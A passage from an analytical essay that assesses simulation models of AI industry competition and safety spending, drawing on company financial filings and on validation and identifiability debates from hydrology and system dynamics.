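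The scoring weights matter much more, and the evidence for them is weaker. Dave and colleagues measure how similar a benchmark's public and private weights are on a scale where 1 means that both sets put the same emphasis on each ability. They aimed for 0.85 on fully private benchmarks because scores on closely related real benchmarks have a median correlation of about 0.86. But they wrote the private weights by hand, and the resulting similarities range from 0.76 to 0.94, with a median of 0.91. The typical private benchmark in the simulation is therefore closer to its public version than the evidence they cite suggests.

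The stipulated assumptions include:

- the weight that each benchmark gives to each ability, on which every score and every gap depends;
- the 20 percent monthly chance of an accident at each company, before adjustments for safety spending, market share and other factors;
- the severity of accidents, with 50 percent minor, 31 percent moderate, 12 percent major and 7 percent critical;
- the way companies work out what a benchmark rewards from the errors in their own predictions;
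- the way investors respond to scores and news coverage.

The accident figures are partly inspired by a public database of AI incidents, but calculating a monthly rate from such reports requires a consistent rule for what counts and some idea of how many incidents went unreported. The researchers used other industries to estimate roughly how a serious accident affects a company. They calculate that Boeing's 737 made up 48 percent of combined deliveries of the 737 and its Airbus rival in 2018, 9 percent in 2020 after the 737 MAX crisis, and 31 percent in 2024. This supports assuming a large loss followed by a slow, partial recovery, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a chatbot, which a customer can replace much more quickly than an airliner.

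### Grading the RAND model

Sytsma sorts the RAND model's inputs into well-established values, extrapolations from older technologies, and speculation. These categories match the three grades fairly well, although two inputs need one grade for the low end of their range and another for the high end.

| Input | Range | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 0.3 | Decades of economic statistics | Calibrated |
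| Depreciation of capital | 0.07 to 0.12 | National accounts | Calibrated |
| a, when the technology gap closes by itself | up to 0.30 | Past research loses about 15 percent of its value a year | Anchored |
| a, when the technology gap widens by itself | down to −0.50 | The calculation below | Stipulated |
| b, closing of the deployment gap | 0.09 to 0.36 | Smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption | Anchored |
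| c, closing of the hardware gap | 0.10 to 0.37 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres | Anchored |
| μ, reinvestment in hardware, low end | 0.003 | Current cloud spending as a share of world output | Anchored |
| μ, reinvestment in hardware, high end | 0.1 | A wartime-style mobilisation | Stipulated |
| β and ρ, the links between deployment and technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent | Stipulated |
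| τ, the effect of hardware shortages | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent | Stipulated |
| Productivity of an AI worker compared with a person | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and higher efficiency | Stipulated |

Even the anchored values require extrapolation. The value for b, which describes how quickly one bloc of countries catches up with another, is based on how quickly people took up smartphones. A stipulated value can still have a rationale, as the 16 in the last row does. An AI that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person working 40, and Sytsma allows for it to be up to four times as efficient as well.

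The best-supported inputs again affect the results least. Sytsma reports that lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the proportion of runs that end in a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point.

By contrast, the model is very sensitive to how strongly better technology can feed itself. Sytsma derives the upper bound in steps. AI software has recently been improving at a rate equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, which is a growth rate of ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 a year. In scenarios by the researchers Eth and Davidson, automating AI research would speed this up by a factor of three to six. Sytsma takes 4, so the additional growth is (4 − 1) × 1.4. Only part of this becomes a lasting lead. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of an economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the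 leader after rivals have copied what they can:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. An earlier analysis gives some support for the one-half, since it attributed 40 to 60 percent of progress at the frontier to better algorithms. The one-quarter has no such support, and Sytsma says both values were chosen for simplicity. Since the formula is a product, doubling the quarter to a half doubles the bound to 1.05. With the quarter unchanged, a speed-up of six instead of four would raise the bound to 0.88, and a speed-up of three would lower it to 0.35.

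This guess changes the results because the program draws *a* uniformly from the whole range. With a bound of 0.5, an intelligence explosion occurs in 62.5 percent of draws. If half of the speed-up lasts, the figure rises to 78 percent, and if only an eighth lasts, it falls to 47 percent. Nearly all the runs that reached a hundredfold income gap included an intelligence explosion, so the headline frequency of extreme dominance depends heavily on a guess that no data supports.

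Sytsma's illustrative example of an intelligence explosion is also inconsistent with the simulations, because it uses a reinvestment value, μ, of 0.15, while the simulations never go above 0.1. By Sytsma's interpretation, 0.15 means putting about 15 percent of national income into AI hardware each year, 50 percent more than in the wartime scenario. The inconsistency does little harm. According to the model's equations, the leader in this example always has enough hardware at either value, so the higher μ changes the hardware gap but not the income gap. The example is also not part of the 4,000 runs. Still, readers could reasonably assume that it falls within the simulated range.

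Sytsma's reasoning can at least be checked in this way. In the game where four language models each play their own developer, the starting figures for compute, capital and influence draw on earlier research. But the builders prompted a language model for the scores on values such as transparency and risk tolerance, then changed some by hand. These scores reflect what people have written about a company or country, which may be closer to its reputation than to its behaviour. It is hard to say what measurement could replace the stipulated scores, though the builders suggest asking experts.

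### What company records now reveal

Modellers have much better data on money and chips than they did a year ago. In October 2026 Anthropic published a registration statement, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue, or about 55 cents of expense per dollar of revenue.

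The filing also provides evidence on growth rates. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and four times as much, $5.56 billion, in the same quarter of 2026. This matches the model's assumption that compute doubles every six months. A shorter period gives a faster rate, though. Subtracting the second quarter of 2026 from the half-year total leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter, which implies that spending was doubling about every four months. Gan treats six months as a fast case because Anthropic was growing faster than most of its rivals and because spending is not the same as physical compute.

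A modeller who takes numbers from company accounts has to know what they measure. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also gives a net loss of $80.7 billion in its headline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes the company had issued, because its shares had become more valuable. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Entering the loss in a system-dynamics model as money flowing out of the company would be a serious mistake.

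Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. Most of the models let a company change its use of compute from one period to the next. That is realistic for dividing up the chips it already has, but it contracts for most of its chips years in advance, so a model of how regulation affects investment would need a long delay before the company's supply of compute changes.

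The most useful new figures show how companies divide their compute. Gan combines the filing with estimates by Epoch AI:

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
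| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The last two rows come from the filing and include free users and the company's internal use as well as research. In Gan's baseline, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, which is at the low end of these figures.

This affects the model's policy recommendation. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers, who would lose services now, or from capability research, which would delay better models. With the baseline values and a small limit on what customers can lose, it should come from customers, provided they can use the chips that become available once development is complete. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the better source, regardless of how many of those chips customers can use. The estimates in the table lie on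 both sides of 64 percent, so the answer depends on the company and the year. Forecasters argue far more about the length of the development period, but varying it between 9 and 36 months barely changes the answer.

Another of Gan's assumptions conflicts with the evidence Gan cites. In the model, the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity, so four times the service is worth twice as much. If prices reflect the value of the last unit sold, this implies that a 1 percent price cut raises demand by about 2 percent, but studies of what customers pay for language models find a short-run response just above 1 percent. On that evidence, customers lose value much faster than the model assumes as their compute shrinks, and capability research should be worthwhile in every case. Longer-run responses may well be larger, so the question remains open. But the square root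 is stipulated, and it would be wrong to defend it by saying that no data exist.

### What remains secret or undefined

Anthropic has published only one measurement of the share of its research compute used for safety research. The share was about 6 percent during one week of 2026, using best-effort labels to decide what counted. Anthropic says in the filing that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the estimate isn't based on a long series of figures.

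In Gan's model, safety gets 5 percent of *all* compute. If the 6 percent is typical and research takes at most 73 percent of the total, safety gets at most about 4.4 percent, and less if free users and internal products take up much of that 73 percent. The model's figure is therefore roughly right but probably a little high. Data from one week at one company don't show how much compute safety gets in the rest of the industry or how that changes over time.

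Some larger numbers in this debate are promises or proposals rather than measures of what companies actually spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and have auditors check their controls, but the agreement does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

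Even if companies disclosed everything, they could still define safety work differently. A team that makes a model better at following instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and one company could count the whole team as safety staff while another counts none of it. This problem affects headcounts and budgets as much as compute.

Gan's calculations suggest that the definition of safety research may matter more than its precise productivity. The paper tests 13 versions of how safety research works and looks for a fixed division of compute that does reasonably well in all of them. In the ten versions where safety work has no effect on capability, committing to this division in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best choice on the same grid of options. When safety work also speeds up capability research, the increase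 can reach 5.9 points. Learning in advance whether this spillover exists would eliminate that increase, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Gan considers only a limited set of possibilities, but the result gives researchers a reason to study how much safety work advances capability before trying to measure its benefits precisely.

The effect of safety work on danger is the least known quantity, and the models assume different formulas for it. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, if a company raises the share of its budget spent on safety from 10 to 20 percent, the monthly chance of an accident soon falls by about 18 percent. In Gan's model, the same increase in the share of compute spent on safety doesn't reduce the danger at first, but after a year the danger is 26 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. These formulas describe different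 harms, so they don't contradict each other. But nobody has the data to say whether either is roughly right, or even whether the benefit comes at once or builds up over time.

To test Gan's version, researchers would have to measure how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk of losing control of an AI. They could not do this by counting published papers or the tests a model passes, because neither count has a known relationship with that risk.

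### Two precedents from economics

Economists have built useful simulations of industries without knowing most of the parameters. *"History-Friendly" Models of Industry Evolution* (Malerba, Nelson, Orsenigo and Winter, 1999) simulated the American computer industry. In the real history, IBM came to dominate mainframe computers. Microprocessors then made personal computers possible, and new companies began selling them. IBM sold them too but never dominated that market in the same way.

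Malerba and colleagues turned historians' explanations of these events into rules. Simulated companies make their computers cheaper and better-performing, mainframe customers care more about performance, and buyers tend to stay with an established brand. The researchers chose parameter values that reproduced the broad story and did not try to match actual market shares. They then changed the conditions that the historians considered important, such as how loyal customers were, to see whether history would have gone differently.

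By the grades used above, most of the numbers in such a model are stipulated, and because they are chosen to reproduce the story, the match is weak evidence. Once the model reproduces the story, it is useful for testing explanations of it. If historians say that customer loyalty made IBM dominant, and the simulated leader is just as dominant without it, their explanation is incomplete. A similar model could take a disputed episode in the AI industry, such as the rapid catch-up of companies that release open-weight models, and compare explanations based on copying, cheaper chips and independent research. This comparison would help explain the past, but it would not justify a forecast.

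Forecasting demands much more data, as Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch (2023) found in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*. Their model represents the Austrian economy with millions of separate households, companies and other actors. They set most of the inputs from outside evidence, including national accounts, census data, business records and tables of what each industry buys from the others. The simulated economy therefore has realistic industries before anyone compares its forecasts with the record.

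The researchers tested the model out of sample, using data up to a certain date to forecast what came afterwards. They compared its forecasts of variables such as economic growth and inflation with those of two standard models. One was a statistical model that extrapolates from past relationships between the variables, and the other was the type that many central banks use, in which households and companies plan ahead. The agent-based model was competitive with both, and the researchers say it is the first of its kind to do so. They could already see the outcomes when they built it, but this test was still much harder to pass than a test of fit to the calibration data.

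This success shows that a model with a very large number of actors can forecast well, which critics of agent-based modelling had reason to doubt. The success depended on a statistical system that measures every industry repeatedly under common definitions. Similar measurement of AI companies' revenue, chips and release dates is becoming possible, so modellers could soon attempt the same kind of test on those outputs. They could not yet attempt it for safety, because Anthropic's entire public record there is an estimate for a single week.

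## Why fitting the record does not single out one model

Better records of AI companies' revenue, chips and releases will let modellers reject some models, but more than one will probably still fit the data. Two models can reproduce the same history exactly and still make different predictions about what would happen if a government intervened.

Hydrologists have argued about this problem for decades. A rainfall-runoff model estimates how much water a river will carry after rain, and it usually has more adjustable parameters than the record of the river's flow can determine. As a result, many models with different parameters or different equations fit the observations acceptably, and nobody can easily reject any of them. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, calls this equifinality, a term long used in the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar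 hills and valleys.

A model with several errors can still fit the record if the errors cancel out. After a long dry spell, rainfall-runoff models often predict too little water in the river. If the fitting procedure is allowed to adjust the rainfall figures, it can add rain to the storms that ended the dry spell and remove some from later ones. The predicted flow improves, but the adjusted rainfall may be only loosely related to the rain that fell. A model of an AI company could similarly fit the record while overstating how many chips the company has and understating what each chip achieves.

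Beven objects to the search for a single best model, which some hydrologists prefer to improve, because the best model often changes with the period used for calibration and many others do almost as well. Even very demanding data may leave several candidates. He describes a 1968 study in which a geophysicist generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and tested them against 97 of the planet's natural vibration periods, the travel times of seismic waves, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia. Six models passed, three of which were physically implausible, and the standard model of the time failed.

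### Why cleaner data may not help

Noisy measurements are only one cause of equifinality. *Introductory overview of identifiability analysis* (Guillaume, Jakeman and colleagues, 2019) explains the causes with a model of a river fed partly by snow. If nobody measures snowfall, melting or anything that reflects them, the data can't determine the model's snow parameters. Careful snow measurements don't help either if no snow falls during the measurement period, because the snow part of the model is never used. Finally, snow may fall but be measured poorly, which is the only one of the three problems that better instruments solve.

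The same paper has a simpler example, in which two regular customers pool their tips and the waiter tries to guess how much each one gives. A total of 20 percent could be 10 and 10 or 15 and 5, and serving them a hundred more times would not show which. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) makes the general point that if different parameter values would produce identical outputs even with perfect measurements, more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

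### Two models with the same history

The two-equation version of Sytsma's model, which applies when hardware is plentiful and the head starts have faded, shows how this could happen in an AI race:

dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x − b·z

As before, x is the leader's lead in technology and z is its lead in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. Consider two sets of values, both within the ranges that Sytsma simulated:

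| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| a, how fast the technology gap closes by itself | 0.2 | −0.1 (it widens) |
| β, learning from deployment | 0.3 | 0 |
| ρ, effect of technology on deployment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b, how fast the deployment gap closes by itself | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In model A, technology leaks to the follower, and the leader stays ahead by learning from its larger deployment. In model B, better AI speeds up AI research, and deployment has no effect on technology.

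If both gaps equal 1, the technology gap grows at −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 a year in A and at 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 a year in B. The deployment gap grows at 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a year in both. The gaps therefore stay equal and grow by 10 percent a year in both models. A record of this growth fits A and B equally well, however long and accurate it is.

If the follower halved the leader's learning from deployment, perhaps by keeping the leader's products out of markets where they would collect useful data, long-run growth in A would fall to √(0.15 × 0.3) − 0.2, or about 1.2 percent a year. In B it would stay at 10 percent, because B includes no learning from deployment. An adviser would therefore recommend the policy if they believed in A but consider it a waste of effort if they believed in B.

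While the gaps are equal, data on technology determine only the difference β − a, so any pair of values with a difference of 0.1 fits, not just A and B. The table compares five such pairs, with ρ and b unchanged, under two policies. One halves β, and the other raises a by 0.1 by helping knowledge reach the follower faster.

| β | a | Growth so far | Growth after halving β | Growth after raising a by 0.1 |
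|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model B) | −0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 (model A) | 0.2 | 10% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 10% | 0% | 6.1% |

Halving β can have no effect or stop the growth completely. Which policy works better depends on a number that is not in the record. A forecast for a world without new policies is much safer, since all five models give the same forecast. Beven notes that a river's main pattern of response is often fairly easy to identify even when its causes are not.

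*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) describes the theorem behind this example. A path determines the equations of a linear system only if it is not confined to a smaller region, such as a line, that the system never leaves once it is there. The line where x equals z is such a region in both A and B.

Modellers sometimes rely on another theorem, by which one path is enough to identify almost any linear system. Casolo and colleagues show that modellers can't rely on it for sparse systems, in which many variables have no direct effect on each other, because some of these systems can't be identified from any single path. When the researchers applied current fitting methods to sparse systems, the fitted equations could be wrong even when they reproduced the observed paths well. Models of AI competition tend to be sparse,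 because modellers leave out most possible links to keep the models understandable.

### What would separate them

The period before the gaps settle is more informative. Suppose the leader starts with better technology but no lead in deployment. In A, the technology gap shrinks by about 14 percent in the first year, because the leader has no extra deployment to learn from. In B, it grows by about 10 percent. The models may be harder to tell apart after six years, because the two gaps in A are then within about 5 percent of each other and ordinary measurement errors could hide the remaining difference.

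An outside shock can also let researchers tell the models apart, if they measure technology and deployment separately. Suppose the gaps are equal when an export control suddenly halves the leader's lead in deployment. In A, the technology gap is about 2 percent smaller a year later, and both gaps end up a quarter below the path they would have followed. In B, the technology gap keeps growing by 10 percent a year, and the deployment gap gradually catches up with it.

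Real export controls are much harder to interpret. There are only a few, so researchers cannot average out coincidences such as a new training method that appears in the same month. Governments also tend to impose controls when they are worried about a rival's progress, so the progress and the control may have a common cause. Companies that expect a control can stockpile chips beforehand, and the rival government may respond with subsidies.

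Evidence from chip controls is especially ambiguous because companies use chips for training as well as deployment. If the leader's technology improved more slowly after a control, the leader might have lost experience with users, as in A, or it might have had less compute for training. Sytsma leaves out the direct link from hardware to technology, partly because it would be hard to distinguish from the effect through deployment.

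Economists are more likely to observe the income gap, which equals x + z in the fast-capital version of this model, than x or z separately. Without some measurement of x or z, even a perfect record of the income gap determines at most a + b and ab − βρ, so it cannot show how much of βρ comes from learning and how much from the effect of technology on deployment.

The speed of a leader's rise is weak evidence of its cause. Sytsma suggests that speed is a clue because the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold income gap sooner. But A and B grow at the same speed, and in the flywheel case described earlier the gaps double every year without an intelligence explosion. Fast growth is evidence of an explosion only if fast growth from other causes is rare, and how rare it is in the simulations depends on the ranges Sytsma chose.

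Measuring learning from deployment directly would be more promising. A company could train two versions of a model, one with data from its users and one without, and compare them. The comparison would miss some of what β represents, such as what engineers learn from failures in service, but a large difference would be hard to reconcile with B. Sytsma recommends that governments track the size of this learning effect and base their strategy on which mechanism is at work. Experiments inside companies could help with that in a way that longer records of who is ahead could not.

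### Finding out which numbers matter

When the data cannot determine every input, modellers can at least find out which ones affect the result. The simplest method is to change one input at a time. In model A, lowering β by 20 percent reduces growth from 10 to 6.8 percent a year, and raising a by 20 percent reduces it to 8.1 percent. Changing ρ has the same effect as changing β, and changing b has the same effect as changing a. But growth stops if all four inputs are wrong by 20 percent in the unfavourable direction at once, so testing them one at a time can make errors of this size look tolerable.

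Sytsma checked the model's illustrative cases by moving key parameters up and down by 20 percent. For each case, the type of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 runs, so it does not depend on the parameters' exact values. But the test covers only nearby values, and A and B would be too far apart for a 20 percent change to get from one to the other.

Global sensitivity analysis changes all the uncertain inputs together, across their whole ranges, and works out how much each contributes to the variation in the results. One common measure for an input such as β is

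S = Var(E[output | β]) / Var(output)

To calculate the share of the output's variance that β explains by itself, the modeller fixes β at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of β. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output.

An input can look unimportant just because the modeller gave it a narrow range. For example, the strength of the development flywheel is the product βρ. If β and ρ each vary evenly from 0 to 1, each explains 43 percent of the variance in the product. The other 14 percent comes from their interaction, because the effect of β grows from zero as ρ rises. If the modeller narrows the range of β to between 0.4 and 0.6, its share falls to 4 percent and the share of ρ rises to 95 percent.

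An older method, which Hornberger and Spear developed for studies of water quality, sorts runs by whether they show a particular behaviour and then compares their inputs. Sytsma's published totals allow a similar comparison. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should include an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 percent) did. Whether technology feeds on itself is clearly one of the most important factors in this model.

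### Why a share of runs is not a probability

About half of the runs produced a hundredfold gap, but that share depends on the ranges the modeller chose, so it does not mean such a gap has about a 50 percent chance of happening. For example, in 62.5 percent of Sytsma's draws, technology feeds on itself, which makes any lead unstable when hardware is plentiful. That figure is 0.50/0.80, because the feedback (−a in the equations above) ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. If the modeller had chosen an upper limit of 0.20, the figure would be 0.20/0.50, or 40 percent, with no new information about AI.

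Spreading the draws evenly is also a choice. Sytsma's central estimate of the feedback for ordinary technology is −0.15, but the average draw is +0.10, the same as in model B. If the draws covered the same range but followed a triangular distribution that peaked at −0.15, 48 percent would be positive.

The share of simulation runs with a given outcome is a probability only if the distribution of the inputs represents justified beliefs about the real world. Here the distribution represents ignorance, which can reasonably be represented in many ways. Sytsma says that the results describe the structure of competition and are not precise forecasts, but the report sometimes calls these shares probabilities, which encourages readers to mistake them for real-world probabilities.

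The simulations also draw every number independently, so they treat unlikely combinations the same as likely ones. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tests how much such choices matter in part of the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of holders of water rights compete for a limited supply. It samples future conditions in four ways: around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and across a wide range covering all of these. The sampling method changes which factors matter most and how users rank in their ability to withstand a shortage.

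### The case for exploring many models

One response to this problem is to add detail until only one model fits. Beven explains that this tends to backfire because each new process brings more parameters, often without new data to determine them. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, tells a fictional story about military planners who try it. Their combat simulation grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, far too many for a thorough sensitivity analysis. The planners eventually abandon it and immediately start work on a successor.

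Bankes, a researcher at RAND, argues that models of this kind should not be used as if they could predict. In exploratory modelling, each run is an experiment on the model, and the modeller uses the results to argue for one policy over another. The modeller looks for conclusions that are true of all the plausible models, or for cases where a decision would go badly wrong. Lempert (2015) contrasts this with consolidative modelling, which gathers everything known into a single model that can stand in for the real world once validated.

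On this view, wide sampling is meant to discover which assumptions matter and which policies work across them, so the objection to Sytsma's percentages misses the point. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), a commentary on the Colorado study, explains that researchers in this field first treat the sampled futures as equally likely and later judge their relevance with the people affected.

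The reply succeeds when the conclusion does not depend on how often each kind of run appears. A claim that something is possible meets this condition because a single run is enough to establish it. In Sytsma's model, the 82 runs without an intelligence explosion show that a leader can become 100 times richer without one.

A policy can meet the condition too. Raising a by 0.1 slows the leader's growth in all five models in the table, while halving β has no effect in one. Doing both stops growth in B and makes the gap shrink by about 3 percent a year in A, so a follower that could do both would not need to know which model was right. Similarly, in Sytsma's simulations, full-stack denial prevented more hundredfold gaps than ecosystem containment at every strength, with or without an intelligence explosion. This ranking is more useful than the individual percentages, although it depends on how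 large a change Sytsma assumed each policy would make.

Other conclusions only look robust. The condition βρ > ab makes it possible to calculate how often a lead would grow if hardware were always plentiful, using Sytsma's ranges for the other numbers:

| Upper limit on technology's feedback on itself | β and ρ up to 1 | β and ρ up to 0.5 | β and ρ up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 86% | 69% |
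| 0.20 | 92% | 78% | 50% |

A modeller who uses Sytsma's range for β and ρ (first column of percentages) might report that leads nearly always grow, and the disputed upper limit hardly matters. This result depends on letting β and ρ go as high as 1, and nobody has measured either. If both are below 0.2, leads grow in only half to two-thirds of the draws, and the upper limit matters more.

Wide sampling also helps only if it includes the serious alternatives. Bankes recommends using several different models for this reason, whereas Sytsma varies the numbers within one set of equations. Those numbers don't include diffusion as fast as in Gan's two-country simulation, so a policy that worked in all 4,000 of Sytsma's runs would still need testing at Gan's rate.

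## What environmental modellers learned about validation

Running many models shows which conclusions hold when the assumptions change, but it can't show that any of the models is right. In the 1990s environmental scientists argued over whether any test could show that. The answer mattered to governments because they were using groundwater models to judge whether it would be safe to bury radioactive waste at places such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

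### Why success does not prove a model true

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Verification in this sense requires far more than checking that the code matches its description.

Their premise is that proof requires a closed system, in which every component is established independently. Mathematics can meet that condition, but an aquifer can't, because the rock is measured in small samples while the model needs values for blocks that may be kilometres across. Drilling enough holes to know the rock completely might change how water flows through it.

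Modellers fill the gaps with auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the minerals and the water have reached chemical equilibrium. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these assumptions. Suppose a race model has company A cut its safety testing whenever company B gets ahead, but when B actually gets ahead, A doesn't cut its testing. The rule may be wrong, or it may be right but A was waiting for a regulator's decision that the model left out.

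The modeller learns even less from a successful prediction. If A does cut its testing, it may have done so because it ran short of money, not because B was ahead. Inferring the cause from the predicted effect is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Other models may also predict the cut, a problem Beven calls equifinality, and two wrong assumptions in the model may cancel out.

Successful predictions can confirm a model only by degrees. The more numerous and varied they are, the more probable the model becomes, but it is never certain. Oreskes and colleagues add that when hydrologists hold back part of a record to test a model, the model usually does poorly and they adjust its parameters again, so the test becomes more calibration.

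The argument that nobody can verify a model is sound, but it applies to every scientific hypothesis. It counts as much against the equations used to design a bridge as against a guess about AI companies. It therefore doesn't help anyone choose between models; past forecasts are more useful for that.

### How the groundwater forecasts turned out

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that scientists can test and invalidate groundwater models but never validate them. Konikow also did a post-audit, which means he compared an old forecast with what later happened.

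In 1968 a hydrologist named Anderson published a groundwater model of two river basins in central Arizona. He calibrated it on data from 1923 to 1964 and used it to predict how far water levels would fall over the next ten years. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the predictions with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted falls were too large by an average of 73 feet, with a standard deviation of 47 feet.

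A large error in the assumed amount of pumping explains the average error in the predicted water levels. That part of the failure came from the scenario, since the forecast was conditional on the assumed pumping. But the water-level errors were not largest where the pumping errors were largest, so something in the model was probably wrong too, perhaps its two-dimensional treatment of a three-dimensional aquifer.

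A forecast for the Blue River Basin in Nebraska looked much better, but only because its errors offset each other. *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*, a US Geological Survey report, compares water levels predicted in 1965 with those measured in 1982, and the overall declines were fairly similar. But irrigation had used far more water than the forecast assumed. With the true figures, the model would have predicted much larger declines than those measured. It apparently underestimated both the water that the aquifer could release from storage and the water that came from other sources, such as streams.

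Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which no model had predicted the future accurately. The sample is small, but the Geological Survey also reports a common cause of such failures, a calibration period too short or too uneventful to reveal processes that matter under heavier groundwater pumping. A model of AI competition calibrated while chips were scarce could fail in the same way once electricity became the main constraint.

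A post-audit of a race model should separate errors in the inputs from errors in the model itself. If AI capability in 2028 differs from one of Gan's projections, researchers should first rerun the model with the actual growth in compute instead of the assumed growth. Only the remaining error counts against the model. They can do this only if the modeller has kept the code and the original inputs.

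### Validation without proof

Three hydrogeologists, de Marsily, Combes and Goblet, replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in the same year that they wanted "engineering confidence" in models, not certainty. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) recounts the exchange. The three pointed out that groundwater models rest on two principles that hardly anyone doubts: the conservation of mass and Darcy's law, which relates the flow of water through rock to differences in pressure. The parameters and the shape of the aquifer are uncertain, but tests on data that the modeller has not used can increase confidence in them.

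Like Sargent, the ecologist Rykiel (1996) judges a model by whether it performs well enough for its intended use. That standard doesn't require proof, and Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that post-audits were useful, so the two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Bredehoeft and Konikow's remaining worry, in *Ground-water models* (1993), was that the public hears "validated" as "correct", whatever caveats come with it. The Geological Survey told its staff to use terms such as "history matching" instead. Its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) concedes that a new word doesn't change how much confidence a model deserves.

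The practical definition is the better one, but de Marsily's defence of groundwater models does not apply to AI. A race model's closest equivalent to conservation of mass is the rule that a chip busy with one task is unavailable for another. It has no equivalent of Darcy's law, because nobody has an equation, checked in a huge number of cases, for how a company responds to a rival's lead. Passing a test on new data would therefore be weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new conditions for a race model than for a groundwater model.

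The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed harder tests for models, such as calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones, or calibrating on one river and testing on a neighbouring one. Similar tests would help modellers of AI competition, who could calibrate on American companies and test on Chinese ones, which have had to work under export controls. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid his tests because they knew their models would fail.

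### Testing structure before output

System-dynamics modellers have their own tradition, in which a good match with the record counts for little until the model's structure has passed inspection. Jay Forrester, who founded the field, and Peter Senge published a set of tests in 1980. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, puts the main ones in order:

1. Compare each equation with what people know about the real system, check that its units balance, and see whether it gives sensible values under extreme conditions.
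2. Run the whole model under extreme or altered conditions and ask whether the real system would behave in the same way.
3. Compare the model's output with the record, looking at patterns such as trends and cycles instead of exact values.

A model that fails at either of the first two stages needs a new structure, and adjusting its parameters until the output looks right only hides the fault.

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas shows why the order matters. He simulated an epidemic with regular waves of disease in a growing population and treated it as the real world. He then built flawed models of it, including one that replaced births and deaths with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month. That model matched the record about as well as a second run of the original simulation with different random noise did.

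Barlas then made recovery impossible in both the simulated world and the flawed model. In the simulated world, the number of recognisably sick people rose sharply and then fell, because they had no children and the population shrank. In the flawed model the number kept rising, because the inflow of people didn't depend on how many were sick.

Another model wrongly assumed that immunity was permanent, which removed the real cause of the waves. Barlas could still produce realistic waves by adjusting population growth. But halving fertility in this model stretched the time between waves from 35 to 60 months, while in the simulated world it only slowed the upward trend. Barlas knew the truth, whereas other modellers have to judge what would happen under conditions nobody has seen. Extreme cases are often easier to judge than ordinary ones.

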